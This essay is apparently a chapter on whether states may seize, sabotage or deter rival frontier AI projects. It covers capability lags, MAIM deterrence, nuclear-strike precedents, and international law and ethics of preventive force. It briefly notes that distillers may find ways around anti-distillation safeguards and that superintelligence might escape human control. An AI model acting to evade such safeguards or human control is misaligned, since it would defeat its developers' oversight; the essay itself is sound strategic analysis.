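The Rival premise is that a competitor will soon have the capability, and Dominance requires the first holder to stay ahead long enough to use it. The same evidence bears on both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of model capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

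These numbers are rough. The May analysis also gives the gap as 8 points on the index. Epoch AI separately finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take nearly seven months. A fair summary is that the gap is four to seven months, which is short. Any government with enough chips can run, free of charge, models roughly as good as those the leading companies were selling last spring.

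The gap between countries is a little longer. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag might grow to nine months.

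*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a very different impression, putting the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Both descriptions could be accurate. On Epoch's index in May, the leading Chinese open-weight model scored 151.6 and the leading American one 159.4, a gap of about 5 per cent, or about half a year's progress. A minister can learn very little from a percentage of an index score about what the better model can do that the other can't.

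If these figures are a guide, the Rival premise is half true for the United States. China would probably have any given capability within a year of America, but it has not been on course to get there first. The premise fits China much better, since its rival is ahead. Yet Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Perry World House's collection, thinks that Beijing might be content to follow closely, let the Americans pioneer the technology, and then put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories but not to wreck them.

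Followers keep up partly by copying. One method is distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. According to ChinaTalk, one Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges with an American model. Chinese developers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after American developers have paid full price for it, and some secrets leak or get stolen. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that America's advantage in computing power, about sixteen to one, should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation halves that lead.

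This makes the short leads of recent years a weak guide to a race between governments. Followers can distil a model because its owner sells access to it. If B's government kept its system secret, A could not distil it, and B's lead might double. American companies have already begun to restrict access. Anthropic says its safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around the safeguards. Secrecy alone would not stop A's spies from stealing the weights.

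### When a lead could begin to grow

A lead measured in months is worth more when progress is faster. ChinaTalk observes that AI research is mostly software work, so a model that can program by itself can help build its successor. Suppose that AI does some share of the work in a research programme instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. If that share is half, the programme runs twice as fast. As the share grows, the speed rises slowly at first and then very steeply, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds it back.

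| Share of the work that AI takes over | Speed of progress | What a seven-month lead is worth at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1.3 times | 9 months |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 14 months |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | nearly 6 years |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | about 58 years |

At ten times today's rate of progress, seven months would add about 80 points on Epoch's index, compared with the roughly 33 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the best public model of May 2026. A could therefore be only seven months behind B and still face something it had no means of understanding.

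AI progress has sped up once in recent years, by 90 per cent in April 2024 according to Epoch AI, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Since September of that year, Epoch's capabilities index has risen at a steady rate. If AI research were speeding itself up, the rate should be increasing, which it has not done so far.

That is weaker reassurance than it looks. According to the table, AI could do a quarter of the research while speeding it up by only a third, which would be hard to see in a few noisy scores. Public scores also leave out systems that companies use only internally. Nobody knows how to translate points on the index into military power, so steady gains on the index might still lead to a sudden change in what armies can do. On the other hand, the bottom rows of the table assume that experiments never have to wait for chips, electricity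 or human decisions, and leading companies already wait for all of these. Mitre adds that in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than being the first to invent it.

### The trap for a state that seizes

Suppose first that leads stay short. A raids B's laboratories, takes the model and gains B's position. Within about seven months a third country has an equivalent model, and B may well have rebuilt its own. To keep its monopoly, A must raid again, targeting more countries each time. If A had waited a year instead, it would have had a model as capable as the one it stole.

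If an early lead in AI compounds, the system would be enormously valuable to A, but B and every other government would see that too. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a state that expected the holder to dominate it might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent this. If A seized the system, it would inherit B's commitment problem and become the likely target in the months before the system had produced any weapons.

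So the more A could gain from a seizure, the more likely the seizure would be to start a war. A would struggle to avoid this problem through timing, because B is the country doing the research. Leads are short today and may compound later, so a defender of seizure might argue that A should strike just before the change, when the prize is about to become enormous and nobody else has noticed. A would then have to see the change coming before B did. But if AI had begun to speed up B's programme, B's own engineers would know first, and B would have guarded the project accordingly.

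A moderate lead might last long enough to be useful without terrifying everyone, perhaps a lead of two or three years over countries that had no nuclear weapons. But that would fall well short of the permanent subjection that A's ministers said they were trying to avoid, so they would lose most of their justification.

### Acting on a false belief

Even if Fearon is right about all of this, a war could still happen. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe and expect it will do. On the figures used earlier, A's ministers went to war once they put the chance of a decisive advantage above about 37 per cent, whether or not the advantage was real. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because they found the alternative intolerable.

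Beliefs about America's lead in AI have not closely followed measurements of it. In January 2025 a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced many people that China had caught up, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in a day. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that nearly two years later Chinese models were still about six months behind. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She thinks the fear persists despite good news because any new Chinese success, even in a field that has little to do with frontier models, seems to confirm it.

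The fear that advanced AI will undermine nuclear deterrents can also be partly self-fulfilling, even if governments only half believe it. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrents to build more warheads, shorten decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack, all before anyone has a working shield. Those preparations would worsen the security dilemma. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* likewise argues that as disarming strikes look more feasible, every nuclear power must assume that its own forces are at greater risk.

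A's ministers also could not easily discover that they were wrong. No one can test a first strike, so B should not trust one, and A's admirals cannot prove that their submarines would survive one.

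## Disabling a rival's project instead of taking it

A's ministers can't test whether B's system would let B rule them, but they could prevent B from getting it. This strategy, denial, is easier for A than seizure because A only has to disable B's project.

If state A seizes state B's model and continues the work, B and every other capable state can try to disable A's project. Disabling a project is therefore the main alternative to seizing it and also the most likely response to a seizure.

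### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, on the option of disabling a rival's project. A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of a superintelligence might endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to stop the project. AI projects are also easy to disrupt at present. Any state that seeks a monopoly should therefore expect others to disable its project, and that expectation is supposed to deter states from trying.

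The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. But a state practising MAIM threatens to act first, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They say the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because B loses its project anyway. Mazarr thinks this difference makes MAIM dangerous, because the nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain by going first, and MAIM makes going first a policy.

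In an earlier essay, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that the threat might not deter anyone. If B gives up its project, it loses the project, and if A sabotages it, B loses much the same thing. Suppose the project costs B 10 and superintelligence would be worth 100. If s is the chance of sabotage, racing is worth

100(1 − s) − 10,

so B should race unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely. If sabotage also did 50 of further damage to B, the threshold would drop to 60 per cent. A threat that only takes away the project has to be close to certain, and one that does more damage is more likely to start a war.

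Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. If A ties its threats to the riskiest methods of development, B has a reason to choose safer ones. B would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. This defence is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than that the threat will deter every state. If B keeps going, A must carry out its threat, and then it matters whether sabotage works.

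### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that MAIM is the default state of affairs and that governments should strengthen it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the forecast from the recommendation.

In his version of the forecast, the United States is in the lead and China is deciding whether to interfere. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China expected that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

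Delaney takes the theory seriously but thinks its forecast is probably wrong. His result is sensitive to his guesses, since raising each by ten points would bring it to 39 per cent. The guesses also aren't fully independent. As he notes, China is less likely to interfere if it expects America to fight back.

Whether MAIM is desirable depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a negotiated slowdown, an American project that finishes alone, and a MAIM crisis that ends in nuclear war. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly escape human control without a long pause may accept some strikes to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear winter won't. A government that wanted MAIM would put its data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest security, so that rivals could watch them and disable them with little loss of life.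 A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres and promise severe retaliation.

The best argument for the recommendation is that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments will spy on each other and prepare sabotage whatever the official doctrine is, so Hendrycks and Khoja want to add agreed warnings, talks and inspections. That would probably be safer than sabotage without rules. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects, and governments with poor evidence could use that wider licence too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war under such a regime as high, and covers ways to move from it to an international agreement.

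### Seeing, acting, drawing a line and stopping

MAIM works only if states can see each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax. Mazarr and his RAND co-authors doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. MAIM's defenders reply that bad intelligence makes any race dangerous, and that MAIM's inspections would improve the intelligence. But accurate intelligence matters more to a government that plans to act on it than to one that plans to wait.

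Security would also have to stay within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that it must be strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to observe and interfere. Few governments would deliberately leave such a gap in their defences, and even a willing one might have little evidence to show its rivals. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, argues that a state can't prove to a rival that it is holding back if its own officials can't see what its AI industry is doing.

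Once A has seen a dangerous project, it needs time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that AI systems that design their own successors could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Even so, if research sped up tenfold, the twelve months of work that A's ministers thought B had left would take about five weeks. In that time, A's spies would have to notice the speed-up, its analysts would have to agree that it was happening, and its cabinet would have to decide to risk a war. Mazarr adds that a state that finished its system before it was attacked could use that system to block the attack.

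A could act earlier, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that inspections would let states enforce earlier limits with more room for error. But a project is less clearly a threat at an earlier stage, so A would be more likely to attack on weak evidence.

The RAND critics also think that neither America nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. Both could be right, because A might be able to slow the growth of B's whole industry but not stop a project that already had its chips and was a month from finishing.

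States also have to know what would provoke an attack. Critics say there is no clear line, and Delaney describes how a leading state could expand its training runs gradually so that no single step justified a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research and development, which they call an intelligence recursion. But AI that did 90 per cent of the research could make progress ten times as fast while people still did the rest. B could then truthfully say that it hadn't crossed the line, even though its lead was growing as quickly as A had feared.

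Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit is. But a government knows when it is attacking another country's power grid. B's engineers might not know in advance that their next model would do most of their work, and B can't deliberately avoid a threshold it doesn't know it is about to cross. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and hope that continuing talks would make the limits clearer.

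The last condition is that sabotage doesn't grow into a war. The RAND critics, whom Mazarr quotes, fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an escalation ladder that starts with mild interference. The early steps would show B that A was alarmed and leave time for talks. If B ignored them and hardened its project, A would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

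The escalation ladder works poorly when sabotage is anonymous. If B can't trace an act of sabotage to A, it won't know who is alarmed or what would satisfy them. Sabotage that B can trace avoids this problem but exposes A to punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM can damage a project without attribution, but without it A can't send the message that is supposed to prevent war. Hardening is also poor proof of aggression, because a peaceful B would want to protect its models from thieves and terrorists.

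### What happened when states bombed nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best available historical evidence on whether denial succeeds, whatever their legality or morality.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear work before the raid was disorganised and had no firm political backing for a bomb. The reactor was badly suited to making one, and inspectors and French engineers would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein poured money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, which doesn't require a reactor. The raid may therefore have hastened the bomb programme it was supposed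 to prevent.

Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. They add that without the raid, Saddam might have had both the reactor and the enrichment programme. That is possible, but it assumes he would have put the same effort into enrichment if Israel had not attacked.

A strike can destroy its target and still cause no delay if the rival responds by working harder. Suppose B has 12 months of work left and A's strike adds another 12. If B doubles its effort and works twice as fast, it finishes the 24 months of work in 12, the same time it would have taken without the strike. If B raises its effort by only half, it finishes in 16 months, and A has gained four. Extra spending doesn't always speed up work this much, so these figures may understate the delay, but they show why the number of buildings destroyed is a poor measure of it.

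Israel's 2007 raid on a reactor in Syria is a better example for people who favor disabling a rival's project. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and never rebuilt it. But Syria had only one such reactor and was soon in a civil war.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected data on the attacks that states made or seriously considered against nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they found that attacks were more likely when a state felt highly threatened, for example because it had recently fought the other country or because the other government was very autocratic. A government's decision to strike is therefore better evidence of how threatened it felt than of its chances of success. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they judged that some attacks had caused delays, but that the conditions behind those successes would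 be hard to repeat.

Iran in 2025 was a much harder target than Osirak. In June, Israel and then the United States attacked its main nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon estimated in July that the delay was one to two years. These estimates differ so much partly because Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the attacks, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and for the rest of the year inspectors could not enter the bombed sites to check what had happened to the uranium.

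The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, in a war whose targets went well beyond the nuclear programme. How much delay this added depends on how much uranium and equipment survived, and on whether the war made Iran's leaders want a bomb more. Based on the evidence from 2025, a large and skilful attack probably delays a programme by between a few months and two years. The need to attack again so soon also suggests that denial requires continuing action.

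In both Iraq and Iran, the attacks also made the nuclear programme harder to monitor. Osirak was under international inspection, but the programme that followed it was secret. International inspectors worked at Iran's enrichment plants until the attacks. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a first act of sabotage may remove the visibility that A would need for a second.

### Where AI differs from a reactor

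Once B finishes training a model, it can back up the weights anywhere, so a strike on B's data centres does the most harm before the training run ends. Because a reactor stays in one place, A would have to act earlier against B's AI project than against a nuclear programme, and would know less about what B has.

AI may be an easier target than a nuclear programme in one respect, because a country that buys its most advanced chips abroad depends on its suppliers to replace them, much as Iraq depended on France, which never rebuilt its reactor. But data centres also earn money, and AI, unlike enrichment, is something a state could hardly give up without harming its hospitals and banks. B would want to rebuild its data centres even if it had never thought of dominating anyone, and its public would probably see their destruction as an attack on ordinary life.

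The biggest difference is that Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the United States, China and Russia have them. During the Cold War, some American officials wanted to strike China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered an attack in 1969, after China had the bomb. Neither country went ahead. If B is a nuclear power, no past strike is a good guide to the consequences of attacking its AI project.

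When both sides are building, delay can also reverse who is ahead. If A is a year behind B, delays B by eighteen months and keeps working, A ends up six months ahead, and B then has the same reasons to attack that A had. The delay makes both sides safer only if A also stops, or if they use the time to reach an agreement that each can verify.

### Making an attack less attractive

The RAND critics of MAIM have proposed other ways to keep the peace while AI develops. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller describes three kinds of options for a state that wants to avoid being attacked.

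The first, protect and preempt, is to make an attack unlikely to succeed. B could spread out its data centres, harden them and keep spare capacity, or it could strike first at whatever A would attack with, which risks starting the war. B has to pay for protection in advance, and A can look for whatever B has left exposed. Mueller also points out that poor odds don't deter an attacker with little to lose by trying. If A loses the equivalent of 1 by attempting sabotage and gains 100 by stopping B, the attempt is worth making at any chance of success above 1 per cent.

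The second, threaten and respond, is to make an attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear weapons probably already deter massive strikes, but nobody would believe that B would start a nuclear war over a minor act of sabotage. Retaliating in kind may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI projects if the leader lost its projects too. And B can't credibly threaten an attacker that it can't identify.

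The third approach, reassure and reward, is to make A better off tolerating B's progress than attacking it. B could share technology, open its work to inspection or offer benefits that continue only while A holds back. It could also deliberately leave its own AI projects vulnerable. Mueller warns that a state can't both maximise its protection and reassure a rival by being vulnerable. He favours measures that interfere little with the other approaches, such as getting better at tracing attacks and building in spare capacity, which protect B without giving it new ways to hurt A.

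Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection of this kind. Nuclear planners used "rideout" for the ability to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would disarm them. By the late 1960s, their missiles could survive one, so leaders could safely wait in a crisis. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), an interview about the strategy, Frelinger says "time is an asset". He and Mueller compare progress toward AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where a government has limited control over the speed and much of the task is to keep the boat upright.

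Frelinger and Mueller recommend making America's AI industry hard to disable, a step close to what Hendrycks and Khoja would read as a warning sign. Such hardening would make an attack less tempting, but China would also lose its means of stopping an American project that frightened it. Rideout is safer unless the project would give America the power to rule China, in which case MAIM is more persuasive. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on the Dominance premise. Resilient data centres would do little to protect A if B's system could disarm it. Against that threat, A would need nuclear forces that could survive an attack and defences against AI-enabled weapons, which are also part of the Rideout strategy.

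Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also invest in intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make its whole society harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one state control over everyone else. If he is right, neither country would have much reason to break its promise. He admits that promises alone wouldn't be enough, and that a single clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything.

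In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, Chessen (2026) counts deterrence as one of seven basic strategies for superintelligence and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions. He warns against committing to any of them too early or too late. For A's ministers, this favours reversible steps such as hardening their own networks, dispersing their forces and learning to trace sabotage. They could still decide to disable B's project later, but they couldn't undo a mistaken strike.

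## Force against a threat not yet made: morality and law

Even if A's ministers knew that a strike on B's project would succeed, they would still have to establish the Permission premise, both legally and morally. The legal part is easier to test because states have written down much of the law.

### The Caroline and the Charter

The usual legal test for striking first comes from the destruction of the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. Rebels against the Canadian government held an island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used the ship to bring them men and weapons. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia acting for Britain crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and let the current carry it over Niagara Falls. Probably one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant,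 overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force used had to stay within that need. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the rule but disputed Webster's view of the facts.

*The Law of the Day* finds three requirements in this formula (necessity, proportionality and imminence) and describes earlier standards for defensive war as often much looser. A strike on B's data centres in month three would fail the test because A's ministers have had months to deliberate and still have other means to try.

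The Caroline affair is also an odd precedent for striking first. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, points out that the rebels had already occupied Canadian territory and had been shelling the mainland. The militia were trying to weaken an attack that had begun weeks earlier. Still, according to Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020), people have cited the formula both to condemn Germany's invasion of Norway and to support expansive claims in the War on Terror.

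The United Nations Charter sets out the modern rules. Article 2(4) bars members from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

Lawyers disagree about how early that right begins. Some read Article 51 literally and think a state must wait for an attack. Many others think Webster's rule survived the Charter, so a state may forestall an imminent attack. In 2002 the Bush administration went further, proposing to "adapt" imminence so that the United States could act against rogue states and terrorists even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, objects that the administration was claiming a right to prevention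 under the more respectable name of pre-emption. In 2004 a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted force against an imminent attack, but told states with evidence of a more distant danger to take that evidence to the Security Council.

McMahan regards the illegality of preventive war as uncontroversial. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, disagrees. He argues that nothing in the UN Charter makes Article 51, on self-defence, the only exception to the ban on force, and he thinks the drafters left this ambiguous on purpose. The argument is weak, because a general ban doesn't have to list everything it covers, and the words "if an armed attack occurs" would restrict very little if states could also use force against distant threats. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in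 1981.

Dipert has better evidence in the Cuban missile crisis, when the American navy stopped ships on the high seas over a danger that was growing but not imminent. Most people think President Kennedy was right to do it, though Dipert isn't sure. But American officials based their legal case on a vote of the Organization of American States rather than on self-defence, partly because they didn't want other governments to copy the broader self-defence argument.

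A has one lawful way to use preventive force. Under Articles 39 and 42 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may identify a threat to the peace and authorise force against it without waiting for an attack. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, even when it concerns that member's own project. If B is China or the United States, it can therefore block authorisation.

### Is building AI an armed attack?

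Training a model is not an armed attack on any of these readings. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. It also held that no rule limits a state's weapons unless that state has accepted it. If B may build missiles, it may also build a general system that could design them. If B had agreed by treaty not to train models above a certain size, a secret training run would be a breach and A could respond with sanctions, but the breach still wouldn't be an armed attack.

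A's ministers might instead call B's project a threat of force. The court considered a similar question in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It did not treat possession alone as an unlawful threat, because whether a threat is unlawful depends on what use of force the owner has in mind. B has said that it wants the project for medicine and growth.

A's most promising legal argument is about timing. The majority view in the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, is that a state may act when its enemy is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will lose its ability to defend itself if it waits. This test depends on the last chance for defence rather than on how soon the attack will come, so the long gap between B's training run and any use of the system would not by itself defeat A's argument. But the test also requires a committed attacker,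 and A has no evidence that B is one.

A minister might also cite the best-known passage of the 1996 opinion, in which the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The judges were discussing which weapons a state may use in self-defence, so the passage does not license force by a state that has no right of self-defence yet.

### Sabotage and theft

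Scott Silverstone criticised preventive war in a Carnegie Council discussion but praised Stuxnet, the computer virus that made Iran's uranium centrifuges wobble until they broke. He thinks quiet, nonviolent sabotage avoids the desire for revenge that an air raid creates. Such sabotage may be good strategy and still be illegal. The *Tallinn Manual* judges cyber operations by their scale and effects. Its experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

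If A's hackers overheated B's chips until they failed, the same reasoning would apply. Corrupting a training run is harder to classify, because B might lose months of work without any physical damage. France has said that a cyber operation can be a use of force even without physical effects, but states have not agreed on a rule. Even if corrupting the run is not a use of force, it probably breaks the rule against coercing another state over matters that state may decide for itself, such as a research programme.

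Copying the weights would be espionage, which international law doesn't prohibit as such. France holds that breaking into another country's networks can violate its sovereignty, while Britain denies that a separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations. Theft therefore faces the fewest legal obstacles of any form of seizure, though B could still prosecute the thieves.

Two excuses can make an otherwise illegal act lawful if it involves no force. The first is that the act is a countermeasure, a proportionate response to another state's breach of the law, which A can't claim because B hasn't committed a breach. The second is necessity, which covers an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In its 1997 ruling on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant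 peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. That is closer to A's argument than anything in the law of self-defence. But Hungary lost because its fears about the dams were too uncertain, and A's fears are less certain still. Necessity also fails if the act seriously damages an essential interest of the other state, and B would say its main AI programme is one.

These categories affect escalation because B may lawfully use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. It may respond to sabotage below that level only with protests, sanctions and countermeasures. A government determined to act illegally would still have reason to choose the mildest method that works.

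### What B would have to do first

A state can break the law and still do the right thing, so the moral arguments need separate treatment. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the most influential modern book on the subject, allows a state to strike first against a "sufficient threat". The enemy must show a clear intent to injure, it must be preparing actively enough to make that intent dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. Under this standard a state need not wait to be attacked, but a neighbour's growing power is not enough to justify war. Walzer thought Israel met the standard in June 1967, after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and moved its army into Sinai.

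A's ministers can satisfy only the last of these conditions. B is working hard, but on a technology that every large economy wants, and nobody has produced evidence that B means to injure A.

McMahan begins with an argument that supports preventive force. All defence is preventive, he says, because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. An attack in progress matters mainly as evidence that more harm is coming, and other evidence could in principle be as good. He imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in a week and has nowhere else to go for treatment. An old enemy tells the patient that he will kill him then and writes a detailed plan in his diary, but the police don't believe the threat. McMahan thinks the patient would be permitted to kill the enemy now, days before any attack.

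A is in some ways like this patient, since it expects to become helpless on a roughly known date. But in McMahan's example the enemy has announced his plan. To consider a case without such an announcement, McMahan imagines a five-year-old boy whose genes give him a more than 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer. Many people would reluctantly agree to keep the boy away from others for life. McMahan thinks this would still wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his rights. It would be a quarantine rather than a punishment, and society would owe him compensation, perhaps including great efforts to make his life as normal and happy as possible.

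In McMahan's terms, the diarist is *liable* to attack, meaning that attacking him would not wrong him. The boy is not liable, and the difference comes from what each has done or intended. McMahan argues that in a variant without the diary, merely forming the intention to kill would be enough for liability. The Oxford philosopher David Rodin, interviewed in Gildea's podcast *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, thinks a person becomes liable only by taking some wrongful step towards an attack.

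Rodin's requirement can be met long before the harm occurs. If someone starts a machine that will kill you in a year, you may stop him today, because he has already begun the wrong. But suppose a man is having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous husband, and sees the husband leafing through her papers, which include a love letter. The man may be almost certain that the husband will soon attack him, but he may not shoot the husband, who has so far only looked through papers. A minister's prediction that power will corrupt B's government is of the same kind. Rodin says explicitly that a coming shift in the balance of power is not enough to justify force.

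B hasn't formed a plan to dominate A, so far as anyone knows, and it hasn't taken a wrongful step. It therefore isn't liable on either philosopher's account, and A could justify a strike only as a kind of quarantine. McMahan sets a high standard for this, requiring that the results of not acting be disastrous "when considered impartially". That means counting the effects on B's people and everyone else as well as on A's, so a minister who considers only A's independence hasn't met the standard.

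The Osirak raid shows what better evidence might look like. Whatever it did to Iraq's bomb programme, McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate. Iraq was still officially at war with Israel. According to the account he relies on, an official Iraqi newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". Israel also believed it had to act before the reactor started up, because a later attack would release radioactive material. A also has a deadline for acting against B, but there is no comparable state of war or statement of hostile intent.

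### Who would be under the bombs

A strike to stop a government's plans mostly hits people who did not make them. McMahan notes that when an unjust war is still being planned, the soldiers who would fight it may know nothing about it, and some will have left the army before it begins. He finds plausible the reply that soldiers accept a share of responsibility by enlisting, but thinks this makes conscripts in particular liable only to a very low degree.

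AI engineers are civilians, and under the laws of war an attacker may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. B's data centre would be a lawful target only if it made an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brought a definite military advantage. A data centre used to design drugs and answer customers' questions would not normally qualify.

McMahan argues that a person's liability to defensive force depends on how responsible they are for an unjust threat, rather than on whether they are a combatant, as the traditional view holds. An engineer who knowingly built a system to conquer A could therefore be more liable than a conscript who had never heard of it. This is the best moral argument for targeting researchers, but it depends on what each of them knows. Most of B's engineers presumably believe they are building a useful product, and they may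 be right. A could not tell from the air which engineers knew of a plan for conquest, and detaining or killing the whole staff would mostly harm people who had done nothing wrong.

A could greatly reduce the harm to staff by bombing the building at night, when it was nearly empty, but it would still have to count the harm to bystanders. Philosophers distinguish narrow proportionality, which compares the harm to an attacker with the harm he threatens, from wide proportionality, which also counts the harm to innocent bystanders. If hospitals and power companies ran their software in the same data centre, a strike might kill people hundreds of miles away.

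### If every state had the same permission

In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban worried more about the rule that would justify a preventive strike than about any single strike. If A may attack whenever it reasonably fears a future threat, so may every other state with a dangerous neighbour. Luban feared that wars would then become frequent and routine. He would allow preventive war against a narrow class of rogue states with a record of violence, but nothing in the opening case puts B in that class.

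Rodin describes what he calls the conspiracy paradox. Suppose state A says that state B has forfeited its rights by intending and preparing an attack. If A has announced a doctrine of preventive war and drawn up plans to carry it out, then A is also intending and preparing an attack, so B may strike A by A's own principle. A would answer that its plans are defensive, but B would say the same about its own.

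Dipert thinks this fear of a general rule is exaggerated. He ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which some players struck first when they detected an imminent attack. These players often did better than those that only retaliated, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction. The benefit disappeared when mistaken strikes rose much above 10 per cent, and Dipert warns that this figure depends heavily on the payoffs he chose.

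The simulations leave out much of A's problem. Dipert's preventive players could detect an attack one or two moves ahead, whereas A is trying to guess what a government will want after a technology has changed that government's position in the world. In the earlier worked example, self-interest led A to strike when it put the chance of a secret project above 64 per cent. A government acting at that threshold would be wrong in 36 of every 100 cases, well above the error rate at which Dipert's results turned bad.

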